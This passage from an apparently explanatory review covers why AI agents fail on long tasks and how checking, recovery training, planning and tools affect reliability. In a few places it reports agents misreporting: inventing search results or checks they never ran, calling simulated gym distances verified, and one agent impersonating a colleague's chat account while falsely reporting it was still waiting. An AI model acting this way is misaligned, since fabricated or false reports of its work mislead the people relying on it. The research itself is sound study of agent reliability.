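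Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on did not show the effect in this test. They were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The models' written reasoning also never referred back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not have the same benefit.

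Later studies suggest that reasoning only partly solves this problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The models did worse when shown failed attempts, and their solutions resembled those attempts, generally even when a label identified the earlier attempt as incorrect. Leading models were affected less than small ones. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven openly available models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake they had just seen.

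The tasks may explain the difference. In the running-total test, a model can treat each turn almost as a new problem, but an agent fixing a program has to read its failed attempts to learn from them, which exposes it to the errors it is trying to avoid.

Removing mistakes from the record is not a general solution either. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns, but the task allows this because only the latest total matters. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) distinguishes mistakes in an agent's record from their effects on its surroundings. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, for example, removing that step from its record does not restore the file, and the agent no longer knows why it is missing.

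Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in agents' failed runs on more realistic tasks. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They judged these cases by hand from other people's notes, so the percentages are rough.

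### Steps of unequal difficulty

The p^H formula fits many results reasonably well despite its assumptions. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three simple curves on 10,664 runs and found that p^H decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. A collapse suggests that the agent has reached some limit, such as how much it can keep track of, and making fewer random slips would not necessarily raise that limit.

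*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. A constant chance of failure per minute fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Halving the failure rate would double the time horizon at every success rate.

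Ord's version also predicts that 50% horizons are about three times as long as 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues measured a wider gap, of four to six times. One likely reason is that some tasks are much harder per minute than others.

A hypothetical agent makes a fatal error on 10% of steps in the hard half of its tasks and on 0.1% of steps in the easy half. It completes 67% of 10-step tasks and 45% of 100-step tasks, and nearly all the 100-step tasks it completes are easy ones. If its error rate were the same on every task and it completed 67% of 10-step tasks, it would complete only about 2% of 100-step tasks. The agent seems to become more reliable as a task goes on, although its error rate within each task never changes.

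Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a re-analysis in which the risk of failure falls during a task, and falls faster for humans than for AI. The way it falls changed little from older models to newer ones. Horizons grew because newer models had a lower risk of failure throughout the task, as one would expect from the formula if the error rate halved repeatedly.

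But METR's success curves cannot show whether the risk falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the same curves could come from tasks in which the risk stays constant or even rises. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. In these, Zhao finds no evidence that the risk falls and, for five leading models in METR's older data, some evidence that it rises. The newer data are less clear, and the evidence of a rising risk disappears for tasks with measured human times. AI assistants did much of the mathematics in this preprint, and Zhao says he checked it himself.

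Some of the difficulty comes from length itself. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models process records one at a time over hundreds of steps. The models handled each new record about as well late in the run as early on, but made more mistakes recognising whether they had seen a record before. Much of the increase came from records they had last seen much earlier in the run. A longer task can therefore include harder steps that a short task doesn't have, such as recalling a decision from several hundred steps earlier.

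Recovery rates vary too. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. In the formula, a 76% recovery rate multiplies length by about four, and a 47.5% rate by about two. Skill at repairing the errors that occur in short tasks would therefore help less if long tasks produced different errors.

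### Steps that an agent cannot do

Being more careful does not help an agent with a step it doesn't know how to do. Suppose one agent slips at random on 1% of steps, and another never slips but cannot do 1% of the kinds of step that tasks require. If tasks are random mixtures of steps, both agents complete about 37% of 100-step tasks, and their success curves look the same. But if they repeat the tasks, the first agent succeeds in about 37% of its attempts at any given task, while the second always succeeds on the same 37% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

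The second pattern is common in METR's data. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* reports that, of the 90 tasks all six models attempted, there were 29 that no model passed, though some of those may have been very difficult for them rather than impossible.

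For the agent that slips, repairing 90% of errors raises success on 100-step tasks from 37% to 90%. The agent that can't do some kinds of step can't repair its errors, even if it notices every one, until it learns those kinds of step. Its time horizon will double faster each time only if each doubling requires it to learn fewer new kinds of step than the last, as Kokotajlo expects.

Most agents probably have both problems. An agent that slips on 1% of steps and cannot do another 1% has a 50% length of about 34 steps. If it learned on short tasks to repair 90% of its slips, that length would rise to about 63 steps. The same improvement would increase the length tenfold if slips were the agent's only problem.

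## Self-checking and recovery from errors

An error has to leave some trace before an agent can recover from it. The agent then has to notice the error, find its cause, repair or undo the damage, and resume work at the right point. If it fails at any of these steps, the error remains. The recovery rate that lets an agent complete longer tasks in the p^H formula therefore combines several abilities, and some may carry over to longer tasks better than others.

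### The recovery cycle

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent never got past the start of this cycle. The agent worked at a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

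Two of the outputs the agent received contained evidence of the mistake. Other mistakes leave much less evidence. For example, a wrong figure in a report looks like any other figure.

To notice a trace, the agent has to compare what it sees with what it expected. This agent didn't, and assumed that Turner had its question. *Wink* (2026) examines a sample of coding-agent runs. In 11% of the failed recoveries, the agent had misjudged the state of its own work, and in 22% it had stopped too early.

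An agent that notices a problem can still misidentify the cause. If this agent had noticed that no reply came, it might have concluded that Turner was busy and sent a reminder to the same wrong person.

A repair can also be incomplete. A new message to the real Turner would have restarted the task, but the agent would still have had to change the account name back. Some actions, such as a payment, may be impossible to undo. An agent also has to know which of its later work relied on the mistake and which actions it has already taken. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite research in which agents restored to an earlier state could repeat payments they had already made.

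When an agent notices an error late, it has to redo more work because more steps depend on the error. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps, always notices eventually, and then has to redo everything from the error onward. A task with 1,000 required steps takes about 1,010 steps if the agent notices each error at once, 1,110 if it notices 10 steps later, and 2,020 if it notices 100 steps later.

If the delay in finding an error stays at 100 steps, a task of any length takes about twice its required steps. If the delay grows with the task, to 1,000 steps in a task of 10,000, the agent needs about eleven times the required steps. An agent could therefore be as good at repairing errors on long tasks as on short ones and still run out of time because it finds them later.

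### Tests that break tools on purpose

Researchers can test the later stages of the cycle separately by making errors obvious. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave models 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions (small programs) for answering them. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. In one version of the test, the researchers disabled a function when the agent first tried to use it for a solution. The agent then received a message that the function was unavailable and that it should try another.

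| Model | Accuracy with all functions working | Accuracy with a disabled function |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

When a function failed, the models had trouble finding another way to answer the question. In 53% to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's searches. When the researchers listed only three functions, so the model didn't need to search, disabling one made little difference to Qwen 2.5. Larger models were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones when a function failed.

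To test whether agents knew when to give up, the researchers also gave them questions that the available functions could not answer. Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying until it ran out of turns. These models are now old, and no question required more than three steps, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents on long tasks. They do show that an agent can read an error message and still fail to respond usefully.

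Agents recover less often from silent failures than from announced ones. ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (2026), has agents complete workflows in which some tools break. It combines four workflow layouts with faults that are announced or silent, and temporary or permanent (*Outcome Monitors*, 2026). Recovery rates were 37% lower when a tool returned a plausible but wrong result than when it reported an error. Agents trusted the wrong results too readily. Larger models were better at both ordinary tasks and recovery, but recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly.

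The right response also depends on the fault. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates cases where the agent should retry, cases where it should switch tools, and cases where nothing will work. An agent that always retries does well in the first kind and wastes time in the others.

Training can make agents much better at recovering from tool failures. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, 2025) trained agents on more than 50,000 runs that included tool failures and expert recoveries. The recovery rate rose from about 24% to 90%, and agents kept 95% of their recovery performance on tools they had not seen in training. The agents could also look up similar past failures while working, so training may not account for the whole gain. This is good evidence that recovery can carry over to new tools, but *PALADIN* did not test whether it carries over to longer tasks.

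### Where errors enter long runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied errors that no one had planted. They collected 95 failed runs from six systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly on questions that require web searches or calculations. Anthropic's Claude read each run and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure.

The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs the error was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26% an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it never performed. The researchers also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

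In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents had received evidence against the error before the run failed. They acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued without acting on it. For example, one agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

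In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. This does not mean that agents never recover, because the researchers chose only failed runs and traced each failure to an error that lasted to the end, which excludes nearly all successful repairs.

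They also judged which safeguards could have detected each error and reached the part of the system it affected:

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| An independent judge reads evidence the agent did not use | 70 |
| The system fixes the goal and limits before work starts | 64 |
| The agent checks a belief against its surroundings before acting | 41 |
| The system stops a run that makes no progress | 38 |
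| The system stores only facts that have a source | 36 |
| A person reviews the work | 31 |
| Automated tests check the work | 20 |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough for it to recover in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the error came from the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it after being restored.

These figures are estimates of what safeguards could do, since nobody reran the systems with the safeguards in place. No human checked a sample of the model's records either, although the model placed the error within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs that had such a label. In just over half of the runs by one system, Magentic-One, a content filter had stopped the system and the system's software had printed an answer that no agent gave. Still, the unused evidence suggests that agents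 often miss silent errors even when the information needed to catch them is available.

### Training agents to correct themselves

Without special training, a model that reviews its own work can make it worse. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems and then review its solutions, without telling it which were wrong. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because the model corrected a wrong answer on only 4.6% of problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

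Simple remedies did not work well. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections taught the model to repair errors made by its earlier version, but it got worse at repairing the new errors it made as training changed it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct second answer taught the model to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, which could earn as much reward in training as making an error and repairing it.

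The researchers' method, SCoRe, has two stages. Training first rewards correct second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to repair. It then rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α is a positive constant. The model gains α for changing a wrong answer to a right one and loses α for doing the reverse. After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. The model now changed right answers to wrong ones on only 1.4% of problems, but it corrected wrong answers on 5.8%, not many more than before. Most of the benefit of the second attempt therefore came from learning when not to change an answer.

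SCoRe covered one round of review on short problems. An agent working for many turns can get into situations that expert demonstrations don't include, because an expert would not have made the mistakes that led there. To address this, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, 2025) had a weaker model begin a software repair and switched to a stronger one after a random number of turns, up to 30. If the finished repair passed its tests, they trained the weaker model on the stronger model's part. In one example, the weaker model failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the stronger one then found and fixed it.

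A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 961 of these corrected runs and 961 full demonstrations, solved 39.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. That was 4.6 percentage points more than when it was trained on about 2,000 full demonstrations.

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far a learner's runs drifted from the expert's on ten problems. The drift grew sharply between about turns 10 and 30 and kept growing afterwards, even though the learner had trained to imitate the expert. Corrections that begin within the first 30 turns may therefore prepare an agent poorly for the situations it reaches after 300.

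*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more direct way to train a learner model to notice its own mistakes. An expert model judges every turn of the learner's run. When a turn is wrong, the learner is trained to write a critique of its mistake and then take the corrected action.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning that rewards only the final outcome, which requires no demonstrations of repairs. But on easy short tasks, learning to recover from errors barely increases the reward. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and never recovers still completes 95% of five-step tasks, so perfect recovery would raise its success rate by only 5 percentage points, compared with 63 points on 100-step tasks. Agents may therefore need long or difficult tasks to learn recovery this way.

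Rewarding the outcome can also reinforce bad habits. Lauffer and colleagues found that agents that got stuck rereading the same files sometimes still passed the tests. These runs made up less than 4% of the larger model's training data, but leaving them in reduced its best score from 40.0% to 36.4%. Conversely, *Bench2Robust* warns that an agent can respond sensibly to a broken tool and still earn little reward if the tool stays broken. Repairing an error also earns no reward if the final tests don't cover it.

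### Giving up early and working on too long

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) tested how the length of training examples affects an agent's persistence. The researchers took about 59,000 completed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 on command-line tasks and trained four copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate them. One copy saw only roughly the first 4,000 tokens of each run, and the others saw roughly the first 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000. Each copy then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems.

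| Result | 4K tokens | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times in eight | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Tasks solved in all eight attempts | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Successful attempts that included a command error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time, hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Training on longer extracts helped up to 12K tokens but not beyond that. The same four models showed this pattern on two other sets of tasks. When the extract length increased from 12K to 16K tokens, successes rose on 11 tasks, fell on 13 and stayed the same on 10.

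Dang and colleagues conclude that the 4K agent gave up too early, the 12K agent persisted productively, and the 16K agent often kept going too long. The next table gives successes out of eight, with average turns per run in brackets.

| Task | 4K tokens | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack an archive's password | 0 | 0 | 4 (27.1) | 5 (32.6) |
| Resolve conflicting software packages | 0 | 0 | 1 (32.5) | 1 (25.1) |
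| Explore an unseen maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (20.6) |
| Repair an old Fortran program's build | 2 (10.5) | 3 (15.5) | 3 (11.6) | 7 (12.9) |
| Collect data from a web page | 2 (6.9) | 8 (7.4) | 3 (7.3) | 5 (9.3) |
| Edit text in a terminal program | 4 (28.3) | 5 (13.0) | 1 (18.8) | 3 (23.1) |

The Fortran task provides the best evidence on recovery because the build has to fail before an agent can repair it. The 16K agent succeeded far more often than the others without taking many more turns. On the web-page task, the 4K agent noticed the fault but either dismissed it as acceptable or edited the final report instead of the faulty data. The 16K agent once succeeded after 22 turns of reconsidering its diagnosis. But in its failed runs, it often had a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and then repeated the same correction or broke the program.

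The results only partly fit the three labels. On the web-page and text-editing tasks, the 16K agent did better than the 12K agent, which was supposed to have the right amount of persistence. The number of successes after a command error rose with training length, but their share of all successes changed little, from 78% at 4K to between 74% and 76% at the other lengths. With eight attempts per task, differences of one or two successes may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the evaluations but did not report repeating the training of each model.

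All four agents learned from extracts of the same runs, cut off at different points, so the study did not compare short tasks with long ones. The shorter extracts also contained less training material. They may have taught the agent to stop early, because a 4K extract includes the end of a run only if the whole run fits within it.

The researchers offer a mathematical explanation for why longer extracts eventually stop helping. If L is the length of the extract and N is the number of training runs, the learner's error in imitating full runs, beyond the lowest error it could achieve, is with high probability at most

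B(L) + c × √((C(L) + k) / N)

where c and k are constants. B(L) is the error that comes from not seeing later parts of the run, and it should fall as extracts get longer. C(L) measures how many different behaviours the extracts can distinguish, and it grows because later situations are more varied. At some length, the cost of learning this variety from a limited number of runs may outweigh the benefit of seeing more. The formula concerns how well a model imitates its teacher, so it doesn't explain why an agent works on too long.

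Training on shorter extracts first worked better. Agents that trained on 8K extracts and then on half of the eligible 16K extracts achieved 122 successes in 39 hours, including the time spent on the 8K extracts. Agents that trained on all the 16K extracts from the start achieved 110 in 51 hours. Agents that continued on a randomly chosen half achieved 121, so the order probably mattered more than the selection. This is evidence that training on shorter extracts gives agents a head start on longer ones.

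### Recovery on longer tasks

Responding to a visible error is the part of recovery most likely to carry over from short tasks to long ones. If a command fails because a file is missing, the agent can respond the same way at turn 10 or turn 1,000, provided it still knows what the file was for. But a longer project may involve new kinds of error, and agents in *When to Intervene?* recovered from those less often than from familiar ones.

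Getting better at repairing visible errors may also add little once an agent already repairs most of them. Suppose that 60 of an agent's 100 errors are visible and 40 are silent, and that it repairs 95% of the visible ones and 20% of the silent ones. It leaves 35 errors uncorrected, 32 of them silent. Learning to repair every visible error would raise its 50% length by only about 9%, while learning to repair 60% of the silent ones instead would raise it by 84%.

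Silent errors probably become harder to repair as tasks lengthen. An agent that misread a customer's request an hour ago can reread the message, which is still in its context. After several days, its context may contain only a summary that repeats the misreading, and the agent has to decide to reopen the original message without any sign that something is wrong. Practice on one-hour tasks could teach an agent to check sources, but it offers few chances to learn when to recheck an old assumption. None of these studies measures how recovery from silent errors changes as the time since the error grows from minutes to days.

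Longer projects also give an agent more chances to spoil correct work. After SCoRe training, the model spoiled about 2.3% of its right answers in one review. If every further review spoiled the same share of the remaining right answers and repaired none of the damage, half of the original right answers would be wrong after about 30 reviews. Damage that hardly matters on a ten-minute task could therefore ruin a project that lasts for weeks, unless the agent has a reliable way to test when to stop.

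## Planning and tool use as ways to shorten a task

Self-checking and recovery deal with errors after an agent has made them. Planning and tool use can help earlier by reducing the effective horizon, which is the number of separate decisions the agent must make to finish the task. A plan replaces one distant goal with several near ones, and a tool or script carries out many actions after a single decision.

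Suppose an agent has to rename a function used in 200 files of a program. It can edit the files one at a time or write a script that changes the name everywhere. The table assumes that each decision is correct 99% of the time and that any error ruins the task.

| Method | Decisions | Success with 200 files | Success with 2,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit each file | One per file | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
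| Script, counted as one decision | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| Script, counted as five decisions | 5 | 95% | 95% |

Five steps is the fairer count, since the agent has to choose a method, write a pattern that matches the name, pick the right files, run the script and read the result. With 200 files, the script would be the better choice even if the agent got it right only one time in seven. But a bad script can damage all the files, rather than just one as a bad edit would.

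Whether such savings make time horizons grow faster depends on how many decisions each doubling of task length adds. If a task twice as long takes twice as many decisions, the agent must halve its error rate for every doubling, as in the p^H formula. Suppose halving the error rate takes seven months. If, with good tools and plans, a task twice as long took only 20% more decisions, the error rate would have to fall by only a sixth, which would take under two months at the same pace. Like other constant savings, this would speed up growth but leave it exponential, unless the percentage of extra decisions kept falling with each doubling.

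### Planning with subgoals

Planning is a cycle. To change a flat tyre, an agent first proposes subgoals, such as fetching the tools, loosening the nuts, jacking up the car and swapping the wheel. It then orders them, putting the nuts before the jack because they are hard to loosen once the wheel is off the ground. It carries out the first subgoal, compares the result with what it expected, and revises the plan if, for example, the spare is also flat.

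Dividing a task this way helps because the agent can check its work after each part, although the total number of actions stays the same. An agent with 99% step accuracy completes 100 actions 37% of the time, even if they are arranged in ten groups of ten. If it checks each group, notices every failure and can redo a failed group once from a clean start, its success rate rises to 91%. If it notices only half of the failures, the rate is 58%.

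Subgoals can also reduce how much the agent has to keep in context. *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 Turbo name a subgoal before acting. When the model judged that it had reached the subgoal, the system replaced the record of its actions for that subgoal with a short summary. The model could retrieve the full record if needed, for example to find out why something had failed. The researchers changed only how the model worked through a task, without training it.

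Over five sets of tasks, which typically need more than 20 actions, the average success rate rose from 21% to 42%. The gains were uneven. Success went from 10% to 60% on Tyreworld, a simulated tyre change, but stayed at 50% on Gripper, where the agent moves objects between rooms. Hu and colleagues used Tyreworld to separate the effect of subgoals from the effect of a shorter record:

| Version | Success on Tyreworld |
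|---|---|
| No subgoals | 10% |
| Subgoals, with the full record kept in view | 40% |
| Subgoals, with only the last observation kept for each | 30% |
| Subgoals and summaries, without the option to recall the full record | 50% |
| Complete system | 60% |

Most of the improvement came from simply naming subgoals. Good summaries improved results further, but poor ones led to worse results than keeping the whole record. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so the test probably used few problems, and differences of ten points may mean little. The system also stopped every run after 30 actions.

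*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to plan. The same model serves as planner and executor. It writes a complete list of subgoals before acting, then works on them one at a time and outputs a marker to label each one as finished.

Training alternates between planning and execution. In the first phase, the model writes several plans for the same task and carries out each one, and training makes plans that scored above the group's average more likely. In the second, the researchers hold the best plan fixed while the model carries it out several times, and training reinforces the better runs. This makes credit assignment easier because these runs all follow the same plan, so any difference in their scores must come from how the model carried it out.

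These are the success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's simulated shopping site:

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No subgoals | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Subgoals, planning and execution trained at the same time | 85.3% | 74.8% |
| HiMAC, with the two trained in turn | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| GiGPO, a rival method without subgoals (better of two versions) | 90.8% | 75.2% |

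Training the two jobs separately clearly worked better than training them together. But on household tasks, GiGPO, which assigns credit more finely than the plain method, achieved nearly all of HiMAC's gain without any plan, and the remaining gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. On the shopping site, HiMAC scored about nine points higher than GiGPO.

HiMAC also leaves out the last stage of the planning cycle. If the executor gets stuck on a subgoal, the run ends with a penalty before the planner can revise the plan. This matters little on short tasks, and the shopping runs lasted at most 15 steps. On longer tasks, an agent that can't change its plan will eventually meet something the plan doesn't cover. Encouragingly, late in training the planner began to end a household plan with a step to confirm that the task was done, without being told to. Jin and colleagues leave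 to future work the question of whether plans learned in one domain help in another.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute in 2025 was largely about whether a model has to make every decision itself. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on four puzzles whose size they could increase. The models had to write out every move without using tools. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight discs, which take 255 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

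Two other results suggested that the length of the answer was not the only problem. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed on a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

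*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, is the best-known reply. It makes three main objections. First, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the study counted it as a failure when models didn't solve such puzzles. Second, in the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped deliberately, writing that the pattern continued and the answer would be too long. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

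Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and note that the models already failed at three. Output limits explain less of the failure. Lawsen estimates that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 discs, well above the size at which accuracy collapsed. With eight discs, Shojaee and colleagues report, the first wrong move came at around move 40. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished answer, but not an illegal move.

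*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, found evidence that was mixed in the same way. It asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer was long, but the model still began to fail at about eight discs. Two copies of the model in dialogue did worse, struggling from four discs on and often moving back and forth without end. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, longer solutions were often easier. The model reliably took 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, which can require 200 moves, but had the most difficulty with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

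The word "collapse" may also mislead. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that many small inaccuracies accumulate inside a model as it processes a repetitive task, and that the output goes wrong only when their sum crosses a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. The table compares this with a constant error rate per step, with both set to give the same accuracy at length 100.

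| Length | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating errors | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |
| Constant error rate | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |

When errors accumulate in this way, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster, which can look as if the model has suddenly lost the ability to reason. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi. The formula fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one.

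For time horizons, the Tower of Hanoi program is the most important result in the dispute. METR's agents can write and run code, so they can complete a long but regular task with only a few decisions. The program is weaker evidence about unfamiliar work, because the method for the Tower of Hanoi is famous and almost certainly appears in the models' training data, whereas nobody has published a short program that carries out a month-long software project.

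### Splitting a task into single steps

Later experiments made subgoals as small as a single move. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move of a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi to a separate language model call, with only the information needed for that move. Their system, MAKER, asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, such as a faulty format. MAKER completed more than a million moves without an error, using a relatively small model that doesn't reason at length.

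Voting works so well because errors at a single step become rare very quickly. If an answer is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the correct answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At 99% accuracy and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. With k = 4, the chance rises to 99%.

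By the same formula, voting can make a correct move less likely. If the model gives the correct answer only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct move to 23%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps where the model was usually wrong in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 had the right strategy and got nearly every move right, but at a few positions they were wrong more than half the time. More votes didn't help, and later calls couldn't detect the mistake because each call received only the current position.

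Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model back some context. When the votes on a move disagree, the model continues for eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and LEAD takes a new vote on the disputed move using these continuations. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can notice and correct. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves, whereas with single steps it failed beyond 11 pieces, or 143 moves. The difficult positions largely differed between models, so using several models might also help.

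Single-step subgoals therefore work when every step is easy, and larger ones are better when an error becomes visible only later. In both experiments, the researchers decided in advance what counted as a step. Meyerson and colleagues call it an open question how a system could find the best way to divide a task by itself. An agent on a real project has to do this before it can use either method.

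### Choosing a tool, calling it and reading the result

A script or command is a macro action, meaning one decision that carries out several elementary actions. An agent needs three abilities to use one well, and the renaming task requires all three.

The first is choosing the tool. A plain search-and-replace changes every matching piece of text, while a refactoring tool, which analyses the program's structure, changes only real uses of the function. The second is forming a valid tool call. A careless search pattern for a function called "total" also changes "subtotal". The third is reading the result. If the agent expected to change 200 files and the tool reports 260, it should look at the extra 60 before it continues, because one call can make many edits the agent never intended.

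Skill with a familiar tool can carry over to longer tasks. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), researchers trained state space models to read from and write to an external memory. These are language models whose internal memory stays the same size however long the text becomes. After training, the models could trace logical operations through networks of 1,000 nodes, larger than any they had trained on. They transferred less well to bigger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, where each added disc doubles the length of the answer. This is zero-shot length transfer, but the tool and the kind of problem stayed the same.

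Long projects also involve tools that an agent has never used, such as a company's internal software. The three abilities probably differ in how well they transfer to new tools. Forming a call should transfer best, because documentation usually gives the format and a malformed call produces an error message. The *PALADIN* agents also recovered from failures of new tools nearly as well as from failures of familiar ones. But an agent has to find a tool before it can call it, and the models that Wang, Hager and colleagues tested often failed to find a replacement for a disabled function.

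Interpreting a tool's results may be even harder. An agent that knows a sales database can tell that a monthly total of £40 is absurd, but with an unfamiliar system it may not know what a normal figure looks like. Agents in the ToolMaze tests recovered less often from plausible wrong results than from error messages, and unfamiliarity makes more wrong results look plausible. Practice on one-hour tasks would teach an agent what its training tools normally return, but it would teach the agent to work this out for a new tool only if developers changed the tools often during training.

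### Subgoals for an hour and subgoals for a month

Subgoals help only if the agent can check each one. Even then, the agent learns from a check that it has gone wrong, but not what to try next. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models attempted logic puzzles either in a single answer or by making moves and checking the board for broken rules. Checking added 30 percentage points for a model that doesn't reason before answering, but only about five for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Opus solved 28.6% of 84 puzzles without checking and 33.3% of the same puzzles with it, even though checking let it see every broken rule.

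The finished parts also have to fit together. An agent building a payment system might write one module that stores prices in pounds and another that expects pence. Each can pass its own tests, and the fault appears only when a customer pays a hundred times too much or too little. Five modules have 10 pairs that could conflict, and 50 have 1,225. Good design keeps most modules from affecting one another, but the agent has to work out that design before writing any of them.

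Planning a month is arguably the same skill as planning an hour. A working month divides into weeks, each week into days, and each day into hours. An agent that can already plan days and weeks only needs to learn to divide a month into weeks. If every longer project added just one such level, planning would fit Kokotajlo's picture, in which long tasks require few new skills.

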